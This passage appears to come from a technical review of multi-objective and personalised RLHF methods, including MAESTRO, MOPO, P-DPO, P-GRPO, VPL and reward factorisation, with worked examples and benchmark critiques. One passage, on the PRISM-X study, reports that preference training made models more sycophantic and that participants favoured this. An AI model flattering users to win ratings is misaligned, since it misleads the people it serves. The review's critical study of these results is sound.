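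Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the distribution during training:

max over π, min over α, of E_{w∼Dirichlet(α)}[ Σ_k w_k R_k(π_w) ].

In each round, the minimising side, called the adversary, draws a few weight vectors, scores the model's answers under them, and multiplies each α_k by exp(−η g_k), where g_k estimates how the average return changes with α_k and η is a step size. This makes weightings that the model serves poorly more likely to be drawn. The policy then takes an ordinary PPO step on weights drawn from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues use a distribution rather than the single worst weight vector because the worst one can change abruptly as the model improves. The model receives the weights in plain language, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective.

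The adversary selects weightings with a low return, but a return can be low even when the model serves that weighting as well as possible. In the worked example with no KL penalty, the best attainable combined reward is 4 when all the weight is on objective 2, 10 when it is all on objective 1, and lowest, at 3.67, when the weight on objective 1 is 1/6. Even if the model were already optimal for every weighting, the adversary would still choose 1/6, which is also the weight behind the max-min reward policy. Min-max regret would avoid this by measuring how far each return falls below the best attainable value, but estimating that value for every weighting would again require separate training runs.

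In practice, MAESTRO scores the adversary on roughly how each answer's rewards rank within the batch. This removes the effect of the rewards' arbitrary zero point and reduces the effect of their scale, but the adversary still tends to favour weightings that are hard for any model. Lee and colleagues accept that the update is a heuristic rather than an exact solution of the minimax problem.

The comparison used Llama-2-7B, with five seeds for the returns. The return columns show each method's result for the weighting on which it performs worst. The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

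| | GPU hours | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |

Bone Soups merges model copies trained on skewed mixtures of the rewards. Panacea samples the weights from a fixed distribution and feeds them into the network's added layers. Multi-objective RLHF took 102 hours to train eleven models, each for a single weighting, or about 9.3 hours per model. Training one model for all weightings took about as long as training one of these.

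MAESTRO has no such lead on summaries, where the two objectives conflict little. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness rank a pair of answers in the same order 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with only 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness.

It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the adversary. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the three fixed distributions, results worsened modestly for the pair harmlessness and helpfulness, and sharply for humour and helpfulness. They didn't include MOC among the baselines. MAESTRO has no penalty for missing a target, yet its policies spread out well, which is hard to reconcile with MOC's results without the penalty. The descriptions of the objectives in the prompt may explain part of this, since removing them from MAESTRO reduced coverage at the extremes.

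The same β also restrains a shared model more than it restrains a specialist. If a shared policy ignored the weights, each of the n rewards would have an average weight of 1/n, but the KL penalty would still apply in full. With two objectives, halving β improved the fronts, although it also allowed a larger total divergence from the reference model.

The shared-model approach is harder to combine with DPO. MO-ODPO writes the weights into the prompt, samples pairs of answers, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred and applies the DPO loss. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it, the model behaved almost identically at every weighting. The original work, which used a larger model and full fine-tuning, did report a spread of policies, so Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their own setting.

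### Lower bounds in place of weights

MOPO is the method in which Agnihotri and colleagues replace weights with thresholds. Let P_k(y) be the probability that response y beats a baseline policy's response on objective k, with objective 1 as the primary one. The problem is to

maximise E_π[P_1(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_SFT), subject to E_π[P_k(y)] ≥ b_k for every other k.

The solution has a familiar form:

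π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · exp( (P_1(y) + Σ_k λ_k P_k(y)) / τ ).

Each multiplier λ_k is zero if its bound is easy to meet, and rises while the policy falls short of that bound. The optimal policy has the same closed form as in DPO, with a weighted sum of rewards in place of the single reward, so any policy that is optimal under the bounds is also optimal for some set of weights.

The worked example shows the correspondence between bounds and weights, using rewards instead of win probabilities. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference model, requiring an average reward of 2 on objective 2 gives a multiplier of 1.22. The resulting policy answers A 34% of the time, B 65% and C 1%. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 give the same policy if β is 0.45. Bounds therefore change what the user specifies but not which policies are available. They are useful because a threshold is easier to understand than a weight.

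The practical algorithm loses some of this advantage. Agnihotri and colleagues note that the right thresholds are usually unknown, so at regular intervals the algorithm sets each bound to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. It also replaces the reference model with that version. Such a bound limits how far a secondary objective can fall during training, but it isn't a standard chosen by a user or regulator. It also applies to the average over prompts, so safe answers to most prompts can offset very harmful answers to a few. To guard against errors from finite data, the algorithm applies each bound to a pessimistic estimate of the win rate.

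With three objectives on Zephyr-7B, MOPO's normalised rewards were 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. MODPO's were 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08. PARM, which covers all weightings with a single reward model, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, so MOPO did better on helpfulness and humour but worse on harmlessness. MOPO as listed returns one policy with no input for the user's threshold, so a different trade-off still requires retraining.

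### When a weighted sum misses part of the front

He and colleagues repeat the objection that weighted sums can't find solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards. The earlier reply was that a policy can randomise. If B's rewards are 5 and 2, answering A three times in eight and C otherwise does better on average than always answering B.

The same reply works for one of the toy problems that Agnihotri and colleagues use against weighted sums. The response is a number y between 0 and 1, and for the prompt x = 0 the two rewards are y² and −log(1 + y). Among single responses, y = 0.5 is a sensible compromise, with rewards of 0.25 and −0.41, but no weighting selects it. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives average rewards of 0.5 and −0.35, which are both higher.

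The reply assumes that the model can produce any such mixture, which Lee and colleagues call an idealisation for a single network. It also fails if the developers set the model to always return its most likely response. With the altered B, β = 1, a uniform reference model and a weight of 1/3 on objective 1, the policy returns A and C 37% of the time each and B 26% of the time. The most likely response is A or C at every weighting, so a model with that setting would never return B.

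Even when the mixture is available, weights may not be able to select it. He and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated fisherman who spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success at both. Any split of 100 expected items is attainable, so the front is a straight line. But with a weight of 0.6 on wood, the best policy gathers wood at every step, and with 0.4 it only fishes. When they trained policies on weighted sums, one objective usually dominated. MOC's policies landed close to the requested proportions because its penalty includes a target. In a language model, the KL penalty smooths the jump between extremes, as it did in the worked example.

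Finally, the reply fails if people want both qualities in the same answer, as with the earlier dangerous question. Suppose an answer's value is the product of its two scores. Then B is worth 10, C 8 and A 0, so the mixture averages 5. Bounds on average rewards don't help, because the mixture satisfies any bound that B does. Developers would have to combine each answer's scores before averaging. Training could then maximise the expected product like any other reward, but the product, like the p-norms, depends on where each reward has its zero.

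## Personalised RLHF: one model conditioned on a learned user embedding

In personalised RLHF (P-RLHF), Li and colleagues give the model the user's identity, and the model learns from that user's past choices how to adapt its answers. Unlike a model that takes a weight vector, it doesn't need a fixed list of objectives, and users don't have to say how much each one matters to them.

The motivation for personalised RLHF is that pooled training predicts a minority's preferences less accurately. Pooled training learns vote shares, so its predictions lie closer to the larger group's choices. In the worked example, A beats B in 95% of group 1's choices and 5% of group 2's. The pooled share is 68%, which is off by 27 percentage points for group 1 and 63 for group 2. Li and colleagues prove that the minority always has the larger error, and that this error grows with the majority's share.

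### From an identifier to an embedding

The user information u consists of an identifier, such as an annotator number, and optional text, for example the person's age and occupation or a statement of what they want from a chatbot.

A language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of d numbers before processing it. It does the same with the text about the user. The user's identifier instead selects a block of T lists, also of length d, that correspond to no actual words. The model puts this block and the user's text in front of the prompt, then generates an answer as usual. Using trainable numbers in place of words is called soft prompting. Training adjusts the block and the language model together, so the block learns whatever helps predict that user's choices. Li and colleagues mostly use T = 10.

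They describe three ways to build the block e_i for user i:

- Everyone has the same block, which may be empty. This is the assumption behind ordinary RLHF.
- Each user has e_i = e_0 + o_i, where e_0 is common to all users and o_i is a personal offset. The common part can hold preferences that nearly everybody shares, such as a preference for true statements.
- Each user has e_i = V w_i, a weighted combination of K blocks stored in V. Only the K weights in w_i are personal.

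In the third design, a user with a weight of 1 on one cluster and 0 on the rest belongs to that cluster alone, much like a member of a latent group in EM-DPO. Intermediate weights describe a user who is a mixture of clusters, whereas intermediate values of γ in EM-DPO represent uncertainty about which group a person belongs to.

The third design also needs far fewer parameters. Llama 3 8B, the base model in one of the experiments, represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a personal block of ten tokens has 40,960 parameters, and 1,500 users need about 61 million. With K = 10, the third design needs about 425,000 for the shared blocks and all the personal weights. A handful of comparisons from one user is too little data to fit 40,960 parameters, but it might be enough to fit ten.

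### The P-DPO loss

The derivation of DPO carries over with r(x, y, u) in place of r(x, y). The constant Z now depends on the user as well as the prompt, but it still cancels, because the same person judged both responses. Write Δ_u for the log-ratio log(π(y|x, u)/π_SFT(y|x)) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Write Δ_0 for the same quantity when a generic identifier replaces the user's own. The loss of personalised DPO (P-DPO) is

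L_P-DPO = −E[ α log σ(βΔ_u) + (1 − α) log σ(βΔ_0) ],

where α lies between 0 and 1. Any text about the user stays in both terms.

The first term is the DPO loss for a policy that receives the user's identity, and it trains the personal embeddings. The second term uses the same comparisons but treats the user as unknown, and it trains the generic embedding. Suppose a member of group 2 prefers B to A. The first term moves that person's policy towards B. The second term pools this choice with everyone else's, most of which favour A.

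If the network could fit every policy independently, all values of α strictly between 0 and 1 would lead to the same optimum. In practice the policies share parameters, so α sets the balance in training between known and unknown users. Li and colleagues normally set it to 0.5. At α = 1, accuracy on known users rose from 91.0% to 93.5% in one test, but accuracy with the generic embedding fluctuated widely during training.

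A new user receives this generic embedding, plus any text they provide, unless a further method infers their preferences from a few answers.

P-DPO becomes ordinary DPO when the block is empty for everyone and there is no text about users, because the two terms are then identical and α drops out. Setting α = 0 has a similar effect even if users have separate embeddings. The first term disappears, so nothing trains the personal parts, leaving DPO with one soft prompt for everybody.

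### The worked example, user by user

With no KL penalty and perfectly learned rewards, the model gives group 1 answer A (reward 10) and group 2 answer C (reward 4). As with EM-DPO's separate policies, this raises the average reward from 7.0 to 8.2, and no user has any regret. EM-DPO still needs a way to match each user to the right policy, whereas P-RLHF does this automatically for users it saw in training.

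As in standard RLHF, each user's policy maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty, but the reward is now that user's own. Since one person's answer doesn't restrict another's, maximising the average also maximises each person's reward separately, whatever weight the average gives them. The same policies are also optimal under max-min reward and min-max regret. Preference comparisons leave each user's zero point unknown, but this doesn't matter because the calculation never compares one user's reward with another's. P-RLHF therefore avoids having to aggregate users' preferences, but it doesn't provide a way to aggregate them where that is still necessary.

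The problem remains for new users, because the generic embedding learns from pooled comparisons and so has the faults of pooling described earlier. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the generic policy gives a new member of group 1 an average reward of 7.8, compared with 9.9 from a personal policy. For a new member of group 2, the averages are 1.6 and 3.7.

Sharing parameters across users also reintroduces aggregation. The loss is an average over comparisons, so if the network can't fit everyone, people who labelled more pairs have more influence on the compromise.

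### Long and short summaries

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on made-up preferences. They took the ten workers who had labelled the most pairs in a dataset of Reddit summaries and replaced their labels so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The base model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. The table shows how often the implicit reward ranked a pair correctly.

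| | Majority (long) | Minority (short) | Workers not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, personal offsets | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, K = 5 | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, K = 2 | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

P-DPO performed well for both groups and matched DPO on workers it had not seen. It did equally well with 40 workers. Even with one extra token per user instead of ten, it reached 88.8% accuracy across the ten workers. The weak result at K = 2 is surprising, since two blocks should be enough to separate two opposite tastes. Li and colleagues attribute it to a lack of flexibility, but the K = 2 model also learned much more slowly, so the cause may be the training.

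The trained model produced empty summaries for the three minority workers, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues had predicted this and count it as a success. If someone always picks the shorter text, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and if that pattern extends to texts shorter than any in the data, the best summary has no words.

The output fits the stated reward, but a person who prefers the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. The comparisons show only which of two summaries the worker liked better, and the model extended the pattern to a text that nobody had judged. The KL penalty would normally discourage such a text, but no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward gap. If the workers had picked the shorter summary 95% of the time, the gap would be finite, at 3 for a typical pair. With the β of 0.5 used here, the best policy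 would then raise the odds of the shorter text about 400-fold.

The workers' real judgements leave much less room for personalisation. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, including a reward-model version of P-RLHF, using the original labels of five workers from the same dataset. A majority vote agreed with each worker 81% to 87% of the time. Nearly all the methods, including an ordinary pooled reward model, performed about equally well.

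### Six preference profiles

The second experiment used a dataset in which GPT-4 had compared answers according to six instructions, in three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. Li and colleagues treated each instruction as a user and trained Tulu-7B on the comparisons without showing it the instructions. GPT-4 then judged answers to 50 new prompts according to each instruction. The table gives P-DPO's win rates against an ordinary DPO model and against Tulu-7B before this training, with the instruction in its prompt.

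| User's preference | Against DPO | Against a model told the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a young pupil | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| For a PhD student in the field | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Concise | 100% | 90.5% |
| Very informative | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Friendly and funny | 100% | 59.1% |
| Unfriendly | 100% | 76.0% |
| Average | 90.9% | 70.2% |

The 91% average shows that P-DPO learned to answer differently for different users. It is weak evidence of how well P-DPO did so, because DPO had to give all six users the same answers after training on preferences that largely cancel out. The 70% average against the model that sees the instruction is more informative. Li and colleagues call that model an "oracle" and treat its performance as the target. But it had no preference training for these instructions, so its loss to P-DPO may only mean that Tulu-7B follows such prompts poorly. A DPO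 model trained with the instructions in its prompts would be a stronger baseline.

Each simulated user also supplied between 8,200 and 9,400 comparisons, far more than a real person would, and always applied the same rule. GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results.

Dong and colleagues used the same six profiles and found the reward-model version of P-RLHF the most accurate of the eight methods they tested. It was also the most accurate on eight simulated users whose disagreements were less extreme. Training a separate reward model for each user came second, up to 6% behind, so learning from all users at once helps.

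P-RLHF helped less for the one user, out of eight, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled reward model worked badly for this user and a separate reward model worked well. P-RLHF's reward model came somewhere in between, as one would expect from shared parameters.

Training on one person's preferences can also undo some of a model's general training. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on one person's preferences at a time. On both simulated datasets, accuracy on a standard test of safety and reasoning fell, by up to 20%. They tested separate reward models rather than P-RLHF, whose generic term might offer some protection, but the P-DPO loss does not distinguish safety preferences from style preferences.

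### Real users in the PRISM dataset

The third experiment used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated the answers and described themselves and their preferences. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 6,431 comparisons, about four per participant. Ordinary DPO also saw the text about each user, so the experiment isolates what the learned embedding adds. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers in the role of the user, prompted with that person's profile and some of their other choices.

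On 76 samples from 20 users, P-DPO's win rate against DPO was 64.5% with personal offsets, 61.8% with K = 10 and 65.8% with K = 100. Against the answers the participants had originally preferred, many of which came from stronger models, P-DPO's win rate was about 61% and DPO's was 42%.

These win rates are inflated because Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. With 76 samples, the standard error is more than five percentage points. Ten of the 20 users were absent from the training data, so for them P-DPO had only the generic embedding and the text about them. Any advantage on those users can't come from knowing their past choices. The paper reports only combined results for the two groups of users. A version of P-DPO that saw no text about the users won 51% of the time on the same samples and 65% on a larger set of 256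 turns from 70 users.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years after they had given their ratings. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which: Llama 3.1 8B trained with P-DPO using only the identifier, the same model trained with ordinary DPO on the pooled ratings, the same model with neither kind of training, and a model with a description of the user in its prompt. The table shows how often participants liked each model's opening answer best, and how their ratings after the full conversation, from 0 to 100, compared with their ratings of the untrained model.

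| | Favourite opening answer | Rating compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No further training | 22.0% | 0 |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled DPO achieves between two-thirds and three-quarters of P-DPO's advantage over the untrained model. Of the choices that went to one of the two trained models, 53% went to P-DPO, well below the 62% to 66% in the earlier test. When participants ranked the models after talking to them, the number of first places did not differ statistically significantly between P-DPO and pooled DPO. The ratings differed by 1.5 points, which was small but significant. Participants said they would pay $0.43 a week more for P-DPO than for the untrained model, and $0.33 more for pooled DPO.

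Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share more preferences than one might expect, and point out that different people ask about different things. If prompts reveal something about the user, an ordinary DPO model can partly adapt to the person by adapting to the prompt. The small number of comparisons per person may also matter. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that on PRISM none of five other personalised reward models beat an ordinary pooled one.

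Some of the preference for the trained models had little to do with individual tastes. Both models gave longer answers, and longer answers won more often. P-DPO kept a significant advantage over the untrained model after an adjustment for length, while pooled DPO lost more of its advantage. Training also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act as a friend, and participants favoured both traits. Kirk and colleagues warn that what people like in a short test may not serve them well over months of use.

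The study also tested GPT-4o as a stand-in for the participants. Given a person's four conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The favourites implied by participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. Across all users, GPT-4o ranked pooled DPO slightly above P-DPO, the reverse of the human order. Li and colleagues included past choices in their judge's prompts, which this study did not, so their judge may have been better. Still, the gap between P-DPO and DPO is small enough that such errors could change the result.

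### Personalised GRPO

P-DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but many developers use reinforcement learning instead. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) adapts a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to users with different preferences. The method, P-GRPO, puts a description of the user in the prompt instead of learning an embedding. Training also requires a label p for the user's preference group.

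For each prompt, GRPO samples a batch of answers. It then calculates an advantage for each one, which decides whether training makes that answer more or less likely:

A_i = (R_i − μ_B) / σ_B.

Here R_i is the answer's reward, and μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. P-GRPO replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards that preference group p has received so far:

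A_i = (R_i − μ_p) / σ_p.

A running update of three numbers per group supplies these values, so there is no need to store past rewards.

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours dominant preferences because its normalisation mixes groups with different rewards. In the algorithm as they define it, though, every answer in a batch is for the same prompt and the same preference, so the normalisation doesn't mix groups. Their numerical example doesn't support the argument either. In it, three groups' answers pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, and the average size of the advantage under GRPO is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. They present this as an imbalance that P-GRPO corrects. But if all the prompts in a group have the same pass rate, the group's history has the same mean and standard deviation as a typical batch, so P-GRPO also gives 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0.

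GRPO and P-GRPO differ when some prompts in a group are easier than others. Suppose half of a group's answers pass overall, but 90% pass on one easy prompt. On that prompt, GRPO gives a pass an advantage of +0.33 and a failure −3, while P-GRPO gives +1 and −1. Subtracting the same number from the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the average policy update, so the lasting difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards on each prompt, while P-GRPO divides by the standard deviation across the whole group. P-GRPO therefore still maximises expected reward, but scales it differently for each group. Since the policy sees the user's description, this scaling matters mainly where the groups compete for shared parameters.

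The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. The model had to pick which of four films a user watched next. Wang and colleagues sorted the users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. With Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO was right 75.7% of the time and GRPO 71.9%, a statistically significant difference. Elsewhere the paper gives 65.8% and 63.8% for a test with four options, without explaining the discrepancy. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters was only slightly smaller with P-GRPO, at 11.3 points compared with 12.5 for GRPO. Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of each user, was almost as accurate as P-GRPO at 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points.

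Further runs suggest that the clusters account for most of the gain. Accuracy was 73.0% with a single cluster and 72.0% with random cluster labels. Wang and colleagues regard these two settings as equivalent, so the one-point difference may be noise. Adding clusters helped at first, but with 50, accuracy fell to 74.1% and the gap between clusters widened to 26.9 points, probably because some clusters had too few users.

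The evidence from generated text is weaker. The reward was similarity to a reference text, such as a human-written review. Two language models compared P-GRPO's outputs with GRPO's under three sets of instructions. P-GRPO won 50% to 56% of the time on song descriptions and 67% to 75% on book reviews. The book data contained no user profiles, so Wang and colleagues used each review's star rating as its preference group and put the rating in the prompt. The larger gain on book reviews therefore shows that the model got better at writing a review to match a given rating, which is a different skill from learning what a particular reader likes.

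## Personalising for users with little feedback

Personalised RLHF learns each user's embedding during training, so it can only give a new user a generic one. Other methods first learn from many users how preferences tend to vary, then use a handful of comparisons from a new user to estimate a few numbers that describe them. This gives a reward model for that user, but generating text takes a further step, such as sampling several answers and returning the one with the highest reward.

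### Inferring a reward from a few answers

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains two networks together. As Dong and colleagues describe it, an encoder reads a user's past comparisons and turns them into a latent variable z, a list of numbers that represents the user's preferences. A decoder takes z together with a prompt and a response, and predicts the reward r(x, y, z). This design is a variational autoencoder, for which the standard objective is to maximise

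E_{z∼q(z|D)}[ Σ log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z)) ] − KL(q(z|D) ‖ p(z)).

Here D is the user's set of comparisons, q(z|D) is the distribution over z that the encoder outputs, and p(z) is a starting distribution that is the same for everyone. The first term favours values of z that predict the user's choices. The second keeps q(z|D) close to p(z) unless the choices justify moving away from it. The encoder can handle a new user without retraining, using only the few comparisons available.

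The spread of q(z|D) represents uncertainty about the user, much as γ does in EM-DPO. In the worked example, an ideal encoder would reproduce the E-step. A new user starts with a 70% chance of belonging to group 1, which rises to 98% after a single choice of A over B.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user by their position among K shared prototypes. User i has K non-negative weights w_ik that sum to one. In one version, each prototype p_k is an ideal point, and the user's own ideal point a_i is the weighted average Σ_k w_ik p_k. The reward falls with the response's distance from it:

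r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖²,

where f is a learned mapping that everyone shares. In the other version, each prototype g_k turns the prompt into a direction, and the reward measures how well the response matches the user's mixture of directions:

r_i(x, y) = f(y) · Σ_k w_ik g_k(x).

For a newcomer, f and the prototypes stay fixed, and only the K weights need fitting.

Reward factorisation comes from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It writes each person's reward as

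r_i(x, y) = Σ_j λ_ij φ_j(x, y),

where the φ_j are J base rewards that all users share and the λ_ij are personal weights. This is the weighted sum that MODPO uses, except that the method learns the base rewards from data and infers the weights from the user's choices.

Reward factorisation allows negative weights, which can help it fit users with unusual preferences. Suppose the rewards of groups 1 and 2 in the worked example serve as two prototypes. No weighted average of them ranks B last, so none fits a newcomer who likes B least. With weights of −1 and −3, B does rank last, because the rewards are −10 for A, −16 for B and −14 for C.

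Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the relabelled Reddit summaries from Li and colleagues' first test of P-DPO. Given ten comparisons from each new worker, PAL predicted their other choices 91.6% of the time, almost as often as for workers in the training data (92.8%). P-DPO's accuracy for new workers was 55.3%, but it was given none of their comparisons. The task is also unusually easy, because each worker always prefers either long or short summaries, and a single comparison shows which. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, PAL beat the best earlier model by 2 to 2.5 points.

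### Choosing what to ask

To learn the base rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They look for weights and base rewards that together predict the entries. The solution isn't unique, since doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Training from a random start is also unstable. They therefore start from a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table with a few factors, and then maximise the likelihood with a penalty on large weights.

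This only works if several users have judged the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets. PRISM has no such overlap, so the researchers added simulated judgements, giving about 50 per prompt.

Once the base rewards are fixed, fitting a newcomer's weights is an ordinary logistic regression. The method saves questions by asking about the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. Write φ_s for the difference in base rewards between the two responses in question s. The information collected so far is

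H = Σ_s σ'(λ · φ_s) φ_s φ_sᵀ + βI,

where λ is the current estimate of the weights, σ' is the slope of the logistic function, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights (not the KL coefficient). The uncertainty about a new pair with difference φ is proportional to √(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ).

Suppose the two base rewards are formality and length. A new user has judged four pairs that differ only by one unit of formality, choosing the formal answer twice and the informal one twice. The estimated weights are zero, so each answer adds σ'(0) = 1/4 to H for formality. With β = 0.1, H is 1.1 for formality and 0.1 for length. A one-unit difference in length is then 3.3 times as uncertain as a one-unit difference in formality, so the next question is about length. In the researchers' tests, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

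Even well-chosen comparisons give only rough estimates of a user's weights. After ten comparisons of responses that differ by one unit in a single base reward, the standard error of the user's weight on that reward is about 0.63 at best. This is enough to show the direction of a strong preference, but not to distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 1.5.

In a test with simulated users, each of whom had two out of seven kinds of taste, such as a liking for short or long answers, the methods compared as follows:

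| | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper describes these figures as ROC AUC, a measure of how well the reward separates preferred from rejected responses, in the text but as win rates in the caption. Chance is 50% on either measure. VPL matches reward factorisation at five answers but stops improving after ten. Shenfeld and colleagues think its encoder has trouble using many examples. PAL does poorly here but did better on Reddit summaries, where the users differed in only one respect.

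They also ran a study with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices were used to fit the person's weights, although the abstract mentions ten answers per user. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to that person. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 choices were independent, which suggests that the benefit varied a good deal from person to person. The study did not test answers adapted to somebody else's weights, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

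A user's few answers may also reflect the occasion more than the person. Someone who wants short replies during a busy afternoon may want long ones at the weekend. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by matching a user's feedback to the nearest entries in a shared list of learned traits, then combining those traits with the current question. The paper reports notable gains when the situation at test time differs from the one in which the user gave feedback.

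### When the training users are diverse enough

All these methods learn from earlier users which qualities people care about. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks when this works for rewards of the form λ_i · φ(x, y), where the user's weights λ_i and the base rewards φ are both unknown. The condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the base rewards could change someone's best response. If no user in the data cares about a quality, the users' choices contain no information about how responses score on it.

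A simpler sufficient condition is that the average of λ_i λ_iᵀ over users has full rank, which means that the users' weight vectors span all J dimensions. Suppose the base rewards are the two rows of the worked example. If every training user gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, all choices depend on the weighted sums 7.0, 5.8 and 2.6. Many other pairs of base rewards produce the same sums, so the model can't predict what a new user who cares only about the second row would prefer. If instead some training users care only about the first row and others only about the second, their choices determine both rows, up to the usual constants.

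When the condition holds, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded regret, meaning that the expected total reward it loses by picking the wrong response stays below a fixed number however long it runs. When the condition fails, Kang proves that the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The theorems cover a fixed, finite set of users, so they don't directly apply to new ones. They also assume a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best response. The result for a fixed dataset, as stated, requires only regularity conditions like this one, though the abstract also links it to diversity. In the main simulation, ten users took part in 400,000 rounds, about 40,000 each, and most of the mistakes came early. "Efficient" here describes how errors shrink in the long run, not how well the method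 learns someone's taste from a few questions. The simulations didn't include a population that lacks diversity, so they don't test whether diversity is necessary.

If a model learns its base rewards from simulated users with seven kinds of taste, it can't represent an eighth kind, however many questions a new user answers.

### Comparisons on common data

Kang calls the empirical record mixed, and points to a 2025 paper by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often did as well as personalised ones. Part of the explanation may be how much the users in each dataset disagree. Dong and colleagues measured this before comparing eight methods on three datasets:

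| | Reddit summaries | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 49% | 87% | 100% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 27% | 16% | 98% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority vote | 81–87% | 33–93% | 51–59% |

The Reddit users are real workers. Personal-LLM simulates users with eight existing reward models, and P-SOUPS uses the six opposed preference profiles described earlier. Personalisation can raise accuracy above that of one shared reward model, but only up to a limit set by how consistent each person's choices are. That gap was small on the Reddit data, which helps explain why most methods did about equally well there. Where users strongly disagreed, the difference between methods reached 36%.

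Personalised RLHF was the most accurate method for known users, but group preference optimisation (GPO) did best for new users, for whom Dong and colleagues supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each from Personal-LLM. In GPO, a small added network is trained on many users to predict the rest of a person's choices from a few examples. It nearly matched reward models trained on about 100,000 comparisons from the same person, but it failed to learn the sharply opposed preferences in P-SOUPS. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using one model for everybody.

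Dong and colleagues rate VPL as able to adapt to new users but don't consider it fair to the minority user in Personal-LLM. The loss of safety and reasoning ability described earlier was substantial on the two simulated datasets, where training on one person's preferences greatly improved accuracy, and almost absent on the Reddit data, where such training achieved little.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,830 questions, each from a different person. Each question has a rubric of about five points that the person wants the answer to address. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that follows the rubric and another that avoids it. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher. Human raters gave the answers that follow the rubric about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting it, and the others about 1.5.

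When the models had no information about the user and had to rely on general judgement, the best result was 75.94%, from Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. It scored 72.4% on arts and 75.5% on society. When it received the rubric and the user's history, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, which shows that the pairs are easy to tell apart once the user's wishes are known. Gemini-3-Flash may have led partly because it wrote the answers.

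Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to an overlap between personal wishes and general good sense. Differences in quality could also contribute, since the raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length and the frequency of words like "the", got up to 65% right, not far below many of the reward models.

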